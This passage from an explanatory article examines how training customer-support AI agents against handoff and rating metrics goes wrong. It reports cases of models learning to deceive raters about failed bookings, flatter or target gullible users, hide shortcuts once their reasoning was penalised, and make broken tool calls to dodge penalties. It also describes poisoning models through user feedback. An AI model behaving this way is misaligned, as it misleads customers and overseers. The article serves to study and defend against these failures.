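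where J_R is the expected reward without the deduction, J_C is the expected voucher use and δ is the limit. Meanwhile, the software raises λ when voucher use is above the limit and lowers it when voucher use is below. A simple adjustment tends to overshoot, so the researchers used a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. If e is the current voucher rate minus the limit, the controller updates λ by

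λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (change in e),

and keeps the result between zero and a maximum. The K values are fixed weights. The e term responds to the current excess, the sum to a persistent one, and the last term to how fast the excess is changing. In a run with a stricter limit of 20%, voucher use fell, then crept up again, and the controller responded with a second sharp rise in the penalty.

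The researchers compared several kinds of penalty on the smaller of their two models, using a set of difficult simulated customers.

| Voucher penalty | Voucher rate | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted by the controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The controller brought the rate close to the limit, while a simpler adjustment rule left it at 34.5%. The larger model did better, with voucher rates of 27.5% for difficult customers and 28.7% for easier ones. The smaller model exceeded the limit in both settings.

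The evidence that the controller improves satisfaction is weaker. Each test used 80 simulated customers, and the score of 2.74 had a standard deviation of 0.10 over three tests. A limit only removes options, so an agent without one should be able to earn at least as much reward, apart from the voucher deduction. The controller's higher satisfaction score may therefore be due to chance differences between training runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also describe only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might have brought the voucher rate close to 30% too.

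An operator could limit handoffs instead of vouchers, but would have to choose the limit carefully. With a limit of 25% in the running example, λ would settle at about 0.4, where keeping and transferring a hard case earn the same reward. The agent would then reach a solved rate of 79%, the best possible at that handoff rate but 6 points lower than with no limit.

The final value of λ can help the operator spot a bad limit. A value of 0.4 means that each additional avoided handoff loses 0.4 solved cases, worth $8, to save $5 of staff time, so the limit is too strict. But if half of all failures are counted as solved, λ settles at 0.2, or $4, and the limit wrongly looks worthwhile.

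### Rewards from simulated customers

Language models playing customers produced the satisfaction scores in the Meituan experiment. Gao, Zhang and colleagues used one model in training and a different one in testing, which provides some protection against an agent that has only learned to score well with one simulator. They acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways a simulator doesn't capture.

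A simulated customer also can't find out later whether the agent kept its promises. In one sample conversation, a customer complains about a cold pudding, and the agent promises to report it to the restaurant. The agent's instructions mention reporting issues to the team, but the simulation has no action for this, and the agent only chats. The language model that graded the conversation gave the agent full marks for communication and logic, and the simulated customer gave it 3 out of 5. A real deployment might well include a reporting tool, but without one, training on such scores could teach the agent to make promises instead of transferring customers.

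The experiment also tested a reward that covered only how the agent conducts the conversation, without the satisfaction and voucher terms. The agent's logic score, which reflects how well it follows the procedure, rose slightly from 10.07 to 10.21 out of 12, but satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.42 and voucher use rose to 41.2%.

### How optimisation goes too far

Because of extremal Goodhart, a reward that works well at first can fail later in training, once the agent starts having conversations unlike those the operator used to design or test the reward.

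Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models that answer written instructions. Developers often train such models on the scores of a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on most of its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

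They tested two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimised models' answers, so that d = 0 means no change. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n
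- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. In both cases the gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, even though the proxy score continues to rise. The best-of-n peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would come at d = 2, or about the best of 150 answers, and stricter selection would make the chosen answers worse. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

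The simplest regressional model, with normal and independent errors, can't explain the fall, though heavy-tailed errors could. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might favour length even after extra words had stopped helping. A support operator could have the same problem with a model trained on old transcripts to recognise solved cases. If customers whose problems were solved usually stopped writing after a detailed explanation, the agent might learn to write explanations so long that customers stop writing even when their problems haven't been solved.

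Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers thought this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

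They also analysed the effect of training a new reward model on fresh ratings at intervals as a remedy. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total change d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. A support operator would do this by reviewing conversations from the current version of the agent and updating the model that judges solved cases before continuing to train. Retraining the reward model doesn't reduce the regressional part of the problem.

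### Why the reward turns against the goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on language or learned reward models. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward defines a direction through it. If the proxy and goal rewards differ in direction by less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction inside the shape also increases the goal reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to turn. The new direction still increases the proxy reward but may reduce the goal reward.

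In the short-staffed version of the running example, staff solve only 60% of easy cases. Suppose the agent starts by keeping 4,000 easy conversations and no hard ones, giving a handoff rate of 60% and a solved rate of 78%. The operator then trains it with a penalty of 0.6 per handoff. Keeping another easy case raises the expected reward by 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.95, while keeping another hard case raises it by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If training follows the steepest increase in expected reward, the agent takes on about 21 more hard cases for every 100 additional easy ones.

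| | Handoff rate | Solved rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 78% |
| Agent keeps every easy case | 36% | 83% |
| Agent keeps everything | 0% | 69% |

At first the solved rate rises as handoffs fall. Once the agent keeps every easy case, it can increase its reward only by keeping more hard ones, and the solved rate begins to fall. An operator that extended the early trend to a handoff rate of zero would predict a solved rate of about 91%, 22 points too high.

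Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such reversals occur in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it can't be used to predict how often the same thing happens to support agents. But the experiments show that the effect doesn't require a language model or an especially complicated task.

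Their remedy is to stop training before the goal can start to fall. The operator estimates the largest possible angle θ between proxy and goal, where 0° means that they rank all policies identically. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the rate for moving straight along the proxy's direction. In the example above, θ is about 61° and sin θ is 0.87. When the agent runs out of easy cases, the rate falls to about 0.21 of its initial value, so training stops with a solved rate of 83%.

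The rule prevented every reversal in the experiments, but it often stopped training too soon. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also fails if the operator is too confident in its proxy. If the operator in the example had estimated θ at 10°, training would have continued until the solved rate reached 69%.

Most support operators won't be able to calculate this angle, but they can pause training at intervals, have staff review a sample of conversations, and keep the version with the highest solved rate. With 1,400 reviews per version, this would detect the fall from 83% to 69% but could miss the exact peak. The agent would need to handle real requests for this check, since simulated customers can't show whether a refund arrived.

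### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough. They warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes reveals a plan to take a shortcut. Developers may be tempted to penalise such reasoning.

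Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), gives the results of this small run, which did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

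If these features tracked the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged ones fell by only about 10%. The large drop in telltale words would then greatly exaggerate the change in behaviour. The frequency of these words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

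A support operator could make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent's reasoning includes plans to keep asking questions until the customer gives up. If the operator penalises the agent for writing these plans, it may stop writing them but continue to stall. Penalising the stalling itself is safer, if the operator can detect it from the conversation.

This can also happen without anyone intending to penalise the reasoning. In the formal description of the Meituan method, the language model that scores each turn receives the agent's full output, including its reasoning. The scoring principles are about the reply, so the reasoning may have had little or no influence on the scores. An operator using a similar method can avoid the risk by giving the scoring model only the customer's messages, the agent's replies and the actions it took.

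## Protecting the reward signal from parties with other aims

Much of an agent's reward depends on people outside the training team. Customers rate conversations, staff record which cases they solved, and suppliers label transcripts. Any of them whose aims differ from the operator's could use adversarial reward shaping to teach the agent to avoid necessary handoffs, even if the operator has set the handoff penalty correctly.

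In dialogue research, however, an "adversarial reward" usually means a training method that involves no hostile party.

### Adversarial training without an enemy

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, used this method to train an agent that helps people find restaurants. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish successful sample conversations from the agent's own. The agent's reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a conversation is successful. Training updates the two networks in turn, ideally until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two kinds of conversation. The method is adversarial only in that the two networks compete, and the developer controls both.

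After 6,000 simulated conversations, the success rate of the agent trained with a reward learned from examples had improved by 7.4%. A hand-designed reward, which gave points for identifying the customer's criteria and supplying the requested details, produced an improvement of 4.2%. Training with the learned reward was less stable because that reward kept changing.

The discriminator's score is itself a proxy. On 1,000 simulated test conversations, the best discriminator classified only 71% correctly. Liu and Lane also point out that a discriminator may give a low score to a good conversation that differs from its examples. They reduced this problem by including conversations that users had rated well among the examples, but this gives users some influence over the reward.

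If a support operator's examples are conversations that staff solved, few of them will include a transfer to staff. The discriminator could then learn to recognise the agent's conversations by their transfers and mark them down, even when a transfer is appropriate, such as when a customer reports a stolen card. This would unintentionally penalise handoffs. The operator could avoid this by including transferred conversations among the examples, from the customer's first message to the solution.

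Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, examined what the competition between the networks contributes. They studied a later method that scores each action instead of the whole conversation. It chooses the scoring function f to maximise

(average f over expert actions) − (average f over the agent's actions).

The second term is the adversarial part. Without it, every action that experts take gets a high score, and the agent can collect that score repeatedly by looping through the same actions, like the program that learned to ride a bicycle and rode in circles. In tests with a simulated customer, removing the term produced more of these loops. A large fixed penalty for repeating an action in the same state worked better than the adversarial term.

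The adversarial version also got worse after about ten rounds of training. The agent increasingly told customers that nothing matched their request, which made the simulated customer leave immediately. A support agent could similarly learn to end hard cases with "our policy doesn't allow that". The conversation would count as contained, and the reply would look like a genuine refusal by staff.

### Misleading feedback from customers

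Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether ordinary users could change a language model in harmful ways only by writing messages and rating replies. In one experiment on a small open model, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were misleading. In questions with two options, the model went from choosing a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time to choosing it between 51% and 65% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

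The number of misleading examples mattered more than their share. With false financial news, 100 misleading examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers diluted the misleading examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% when it had seen no misleading examples. A company therefore can't assume that a large amount of honest feedback will outweigh a few hundred dishonest ratings.

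The effect on facts was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 examples were misleading, it made the false claim only 16% of the time. But with the original 2,000 examples, it showed an insecure coding habit in 60% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between behaviours it already knows than to override its knowledge. Deciding whether to transfer a customer seems closer to the coding case, since the agent already knows how to transfer the customer and how to keep helping, but the experiments didn't include support agents.

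Most customers have little reason to make handoffs look unnecessary. A fraudster might have one, because staff are more likely than the agent to question a refund claim. He could teach the agent to stop transferring such claims by rating it highly whenever it pays without involving staff. The operator can limit this by capping the number of ratings it uses from any one customer, and by checking whether highly rated refunds later turn out to be fraudulent. A cap set as a share of all feedback would be less effective, because it would allow more misleading ratings as the company grew.

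Honest feedback can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of Meta's assistant trained partly to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about 0.1% of replies. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, or about 280 more per million replies. Its helpfulness score, given by a separate model, fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions.

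Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, so the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with approval. The assistant then sometimes ended conversations before users had finished. In customer support, this could both raise ratings and lower the handoff rate, and an operator might take that agreement as confirmation that service had improved.

### Labels from staff and suppliers

Support staff see more of a case than customers do, so they are a natural source of training labels. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that suggests replies to support staff and learns from their reactions. Forty staff members labelled more than 5,000 cases as they worked. They chose between two suggested replies, recorded whether they had used one and why, and assessed the help material it was based on.

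An operator could collect judgements about handoffs in the same way, but the people making them may have a stake in the result. Employees who fear for their jobs may mark too many conversations as needing a person. A team leader with a long queue may mark necessary transfers as unnecessary. A supplier that sells the agent and also labels its transcripts has a reason to underreport necessary transfers too, even without a target.

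Airbnb used human reviewers and a language model to look for conflicts between the labels and what staff had told customers. Automatic filtering also removed 14.3% of the examples before training the search component and 34.5% before training the component that writes replies. The filter improved search and the choice of sources but made no significant difference to the helpfulness or correctness of replies. Checks like these are good at finding careless labels, but they would miss a team leader who turns customers away and then labels their requests for a person as unnecessary, because the label matches what the leader did.

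In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under one existing training method, a single labeller who strategically misreports their preferences can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Ordinary disagreements among staff would probably do much less harm than this worst case, but an operator can't expect to remove every incentive to misreport without giving up some performance.

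Bad labels are also hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected replies in some of the comparisons used to train reward models. Swapping 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the easiest 30% left it largely intact. With half the labels swapped, picking the best of up to 64 replies with the reward model was no better than picking at random, although the winning score kept rising as the number of replies grew.

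For handoffs, the cases that are hard to judge are borderline transfers. A labeller who is honest about clear cases, such as stolen cards and parcel tracking, but consistently marks borderline transfers as unnecessary could do a lot of damage to the reward signal while agreeing with colleagues on most cases.

Asking labellers to confirm their answers is unlikely to help. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of replies and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some gave reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected.

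### Policies that learn to influence their raters

The agent can also influence the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

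| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | Not being told that the booking had failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice about a risky action | Conversations in which they took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
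| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking setting is the closest to customer support. There, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give a low rating if the agent mentioned it. A support agent whose refund tool fails is in the same position. Transferring the customer reveals the failure, while saying the refund is on its way earns a good rating and avoids a handoff.

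In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a minority of users reward it, with background descriptions suggesting that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while responding appropriately to almost everyone else. It could still single them out when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

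In the running example, suppose 200 customers a month, or 2%, have hard cases that the agent used to transfer, and the agent learns to talk them out of seeing a person. The handoff rate falls from 40% to 38%. Of these customers, 60 now get their problems solved instead of 140, so the overall solved rate falls from 83% to 82.2%. A monthly review of 400 random conversations would include only about eight of these cases. Reviewers would be more likely to find them if they concentrated on conversations in which a customer asked for a person, didn't reach one and still gave a high rating.

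Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce harmful behaviour. First, they mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. Second, they had a stronger language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this filter: a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

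In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from learning to lie about successful bookings. The policy instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter had trouble detecting this as harmful. An operator that filters out false promises of refunds could similarly end up with an agent that persuades customers that their claims aren't worth pursuing.

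Standard tests did not help much either, because scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often hardly changed after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples made some models look safer, but they still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the setting about risky actions. It therefore can't show how often a deployed support agent would learn such behaviour. The results also appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect paid reviewers to be harder to exploit than users, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

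### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

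OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks specifically tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The live trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to get.

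OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the update also included changes involving memory and more recent data, so the account doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

A support operator could weaken its main signal in the same way. With a handoff charge of 0.25, transferring a hard case in the running example earns 0.15 more than keeping it (0.70 − 0.25 − 0.30). Suppose the operator adds a reward of w for each thumbs-up. If 90% of customers approve of a confident answer from the agent and 60% approve after waiting for staff, the added reward favours keeping the case by an average of 0.3w. Once w exceeds 0.5, this outweighs the 0.15, so the agent keeps every hard case and the solved rate falls from 85% to 69%.

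In the Alibaba experiment, customers rated chats with the software lower than chats with staff, so adding customer ratings to the reward might at first encourage transfers. But the result doesn't show how customers would rate an agent trained to please them.

### Whether a policy can be an adversary

Nobody in the Williams experiment wanted to mislead users, so the policy's behaviour fits the earlier definition of reward hacking.

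The failure is still arguably adversarial. The policy's errors were concentrated among the people most open to influence, and when the researchers blocked one kind of deception, the policy learned a less obvious one. An operator would see much the same pattern from a dishonest supplier.

The policy's written reasoning is inconclusive. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason privately before replying, it often expressed a willingness to manipulate users, almost always supposedly for their own good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

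*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses. The company originally discarded attempts in which the model called a software tool incorrectly. The model came to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt couldn't earn a negative reward. Training could produce this behaviour without any plan, although the team describes it as deliberate. If ordinary failures become less likely and broken calls go unpenalised, broken calls make up a growing share of attempts. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

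An operator creates the same weakness if it removes abandoned chats from its training data. The agent is then penalised for transferring a customer with a hard case but not for driving that customer away.

It seems best to reserve the term "adversarial reward shaping" for people and companies. An operator can question them, pay them differently or replace them, but can't do any of this with a policy. The operator should still be just as suspicious of the ratings a policy receives, because errors that the policy has learned to produce won't average out like random noise.

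### Checks on the training data

The operator needs to know who supplied each label, which version of the agent it concerns and whether the supplier gains from the answer. It can then train the reward model with each source left out in turn. If removing one supplier's labels makes the agent transfer many more borderline cases, those labels are worth checking. The operator should also record which conversations it discards and why, because this would reveal a problem like Cursor's.

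Provenance also helps with accidental errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, but nobody found the bug until months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand.

Limiting each source's weight reduces the damage from a bad label that goes undetected. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeller's preferences separately and combining them with a median instead of an average. Under extra assumptions, including that each labeller has judged a wide range of cases, labellers then have little incentive to misreport, and the policy approaches the best one as labellers and data increase.

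For example, five teams might estimate how much a transfer raises the chance of solving a hard case. Four report 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42. The fifth wants fewer transfers and reports −1, the lowest possible figure. This pulls the average down to 0.11, below the handoff charge of 0.25, so an agent trained on the average would keep hard cases, whereas one trained on the median of 0.38 would transfer them. The median fails if most teams share a bias, for instance because they all belong to one supplier. It also doesn't correct for an agent that has learned to please customers in general, since no single source then stands out.

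Detecting a shared bias requires labels from outside the process. Let μ be the chance that the records show a solved case as unsolved, and ν the chance that they show an unsolved case as solved. Then

recorded solved rate = (1 − μ − ν) × true solved rate + ν.

When the records count half of the agent's failures on hard cases as solved, as in the earlier example, μ is 0, ν is 0.5 and the recorded rate is 65%. Perfect records of an agent that solved 65% would show the same rate, and more records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about feedback in general, and uses a small set of reliable labels to estimate the error rates.

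They also stress that these rates differ from case to case. Suppose the records are accurate for staff, and the recorded rates for hard cases are 65% for the agent and 70% for staff. If the operator corrects both with an average ν of 0.25, the corrected rates are 53% and 60%. A transfer then appears to add 7 percentage points instead of 40, and the agent will keep hard cases. The operator therefore has to measure the error separately for contained and transferred conversations.

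This doesn't require many reviews. If experts check 100 hard cases that the agent kept and the records show as solved, they should find that about 54 were not solved. Even with a margin of error of 10 points, that would show the records are unreliable. The experts should work from order and payment records, because an agent that can convince a customer that a refund is coming might also convince someone reading the transcript. The operator should also keep the experts' labels out of the training data and choose experts who don't report to anyone whose labels they are checking.

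## Watching for gaming once the metric is in use

People can distort the handoff rate after training even if the training labels were clean. The records that make it look like a good proxy usually come from a time when nobody gained much by changing it. Once an operator announces a target and pays for meeting it, managers and suppliers have a reason to change the count in whatever way is easiest.

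### What a target changes

Some English hospitals gamed the waiting-time targets that the government set for emergency departments in the 2000s. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises a 2006 case study of this by Bevan and Hood. Hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen in less than four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. The 21-point gap is hard to explain by patients misremembering or counting from an earlier start.

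Bevan and Hood also list three habits of Soviet factory directors that have close equivalents in a support operation. Directors exceeded the plan only slightly, since a big success would raise next year's target. A support manager who could get the handoff rate down to 30% may stop at 34% for the same reason. Results bunched just on the right side of the target, and directors neglected whatever the plan didn't measure, which in customer support would often be the hard cases.

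Past gaming can make honest people look worse. Thomas and Uminsky describe American teachers who risked dismissal because their pupils' scores seemed to have dropped, when cheating had inflated the earlier scores. Similarly, a new manager who stops a team from relabelling its transfers will appear to have caused a jump in handoffs.

### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into cases where the operator offers an incentive and cases where it doesn't. They call one of the cases without an incentive Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

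In this model, the operator's metric equals its goal plus another influence, X. The other party chooses first, using a metric equal to its own goal multiplied by X. Suppose a supplier has built four versions of an agent. Two hide the button for reaching a person and two display it prominently, and one of each pair includes an expensive add-on that has no effect on handoffs. If hiding the button and including the add-on each count as +1, and their opposites as −1, the product is +1 for the version with a hidden button and the add-on, and for the version with a prominent button and no add-on. The supplier offers only these two. The operator picks the one with fewer handoffs, and so buys the add-on. The supplier could bring this about because it knew how the operator would choose, even though the operator never rewarded it for a low handoff rate.

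In the cobra effect, the operator rewards the other party based on the metric, so that party's new goal is its old goal plus the operator's metric. It then looks for a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved in the operator's past data. For example, if staff have always logged transfers as transfers, labelling can't explain any of the past variation in the handoff rate. Once a bonus depends on the rate, a manager may start logging transfers as "scheduled callbacks" so that they don't count as handoffs. Past data would not have revealed this risk, because nobody had relabelled transfers before.

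Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the other party only selects more aggressively among existing options. A manager with a bonus at stake might try 20 prompts and report only the best week, which exaggerates the gain even though nobody has hidden or relabelled anything.

### What managers, customers and models can do

The table applies five responses to the running example, which starts with a handoff rate of 40% and a solved rate of 83%. It assumes that staff can absorb any extra work.

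| Response | Reported handoff rate | Solved rate |
|---|---|---|
| A manager relabels 500 transfers as callbacks | 35% | 83% |
| A manager hides the button, which stops a fifth of all transfers | 32% | 80.2% |
| A supplier with a fee per resolution has the agent keep everything | 0% | 69% |
| 1,000 more customers with easy cases demand a person at once | 50% | 83% |
| A model told to stay at 25% keeps 1,500 more hard cases | 25% | 77% |

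Relabelling doesn't directly hurt customers, but it misleads whoever plans the staffing. A planner who believes the 35% figure will schedule staff for 3,500 conversations, but 4,000 will arrive.

Hiding the button hurts customers, and less obvious tactics can have the same effect. Smart Customer Service's *Goodhart's Law Is Eating Your Voice AI Rollout* points out that containment can rise because a voice agent refuses to escalate, sends the caller round in loops or confidently completes the wrong action. It recommends also tracking serious errors, such as incorrect refunds, and whether each handoff passes on the context and involves little repetition. It also warns that average call length improves when someone transfers a caller early or ends the call too soon. If a company pays its automation team for containment and its staff for short calls, the automation team therefore has a reason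 to keep callers in the automated system, and the staff have a reason to get callers off the line quickly.

Customers also adapt to the system, without being paid to. Someone who has wasted ten minutes with an agent may start the next conversation by typing "human". If 1,000 customers with easy cases do this, staff have a quarter more work but solve no more problems. Requests for a person also become a weaker sign of a hard case, as the share of transfers that are hard falls from 88% to 70%. The operator may respond by ignoring the first request, but this teaches customers to ask more forcefully and delays those who need a person. These customers are protecting themselves against an agent that has failed them before, and the operator can win them back only by making the agent useful enough to talk to.

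### Paying a supplier per resolution

A supplier's behaviour depends on its contract. When Intercom launched Fin in 2023, it charged $0.99 per resolution. Salesforce launched the competing Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent resolved the issue.

There is a good case for paying by outcome, because the operator doesn't pay for failed attempts and the supplier has a direct reason to improve its product. If the agent in the running example handled every conversation and learned to solve 70% of hard cases instead of 30%, the supplier would collect 1,600 more fees a month. If it charged per conversation instead, the improvement wouldn't change its revenue.

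Suppliers have also started to move away from containment as a selling point. In *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* (Nicole, 2026), Zoom's head of AI product for customer service said that many customers had measured only containment a year or 18 months earlier. Zoom now promotes "conversation to completion", which means finishing the caller's task.

A fee per resolution would give the supplier a bad incentive even if everyone could see exactly which problems were solved. At $0.99 per solved case, a hard case earns the supplier about $0.30 on average if the agent keeps it and nothing if it goes to staff. The supplier therefore gains from keeping the case, although staff are more than twice as likely to solve it. With the earlier values of $20 for a solved case and $5 for the staff time in a transfer, each hard case the agent keeps costs the operator about $3. The usual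 objection to these fees is a separate one, that suppliers define a resolution generously, for instance by counting a customer's silence.

The operator could fix this by also paying for transfers. With any fee between about $0.30 and $0.94 per transfer, the supplier would profit most by passing on hard cases and keeping easy ones. This works only if the operator pays for problems that were really solved. If a customer's silence counts as a resolution, a hard case that the agent keeps can earn as much as an easy one, and no transfer fee will lead the supplier to pass on only the hard cases.

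Suppliers have less freedom than this example assumes. Operators often write the transfer rules, and a supplier that angers its clients' customers may lose the contract. These limits are weaker when the operator judges the supplier by the handoff rate, because its failures then look like good performance.

### Telling gaming from improvement

A fall in the handoff rate after a bonus begins may be real progress or gaming. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people know the rule used to judge them and can change its inputs.

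*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses school admissions as an example. The number of books in a home is highly correlated with a child's success at school, but if a school used it to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant may then alter his features at a cost, which he does whenever acceptance is worth more to him than that cost. Jury tries to classify people correctly according to their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes.

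Suppose an operator wants to give a $2,000 monthly bonus to teams whose true handoff rate is below 35%. Each team handles 10,000 conversations, and relabelling a transfer costs the manager $10 in effort and risk. To get the bonus, a manager will relabel up to 200 transfers, which lowers the reported rate by 2 percentage points. If the operator announces a threshold of 33%, only teams with a true rate below 35% will find it worth reaching, but a team at 34% will miss out if it reports honestly and must relabel 100 transfers to qualify. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, note that rules of this kind can be too conservative and impose social costs.

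Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and partly misjudged how hard gaming was for the spammers. They argue that keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence, because rules leak and people can infer them from the results. A team manager who sees a bonus figure every month would soon work out the rule.

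Their model treats every change as gaming, since Jury cares only about the original features. Miller and colleagues separate gaming from improvement by what happens to the goal. They define the improvement that a rule produces as

(average goal after people respond to the rule) − (average goal before).

The rule encourages improvement if the result is positive and gaming otherwise. In the running example, the agent can reach a handoff rate of 35% without improving, by keeping either 500 more hard cases, which lowers the solved rate, or 500 more easy ones, which doesn't change it. But if the agent first learns to solve 70% of hard cases and then keeps 500 more of them, the solved rate rises by 2 points.

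Strictly, the definition counts the easy cases as gaming, even though the company saves staff time and no customer is worse off. An operator that cares about cost should include it in the goal before applying the definition.

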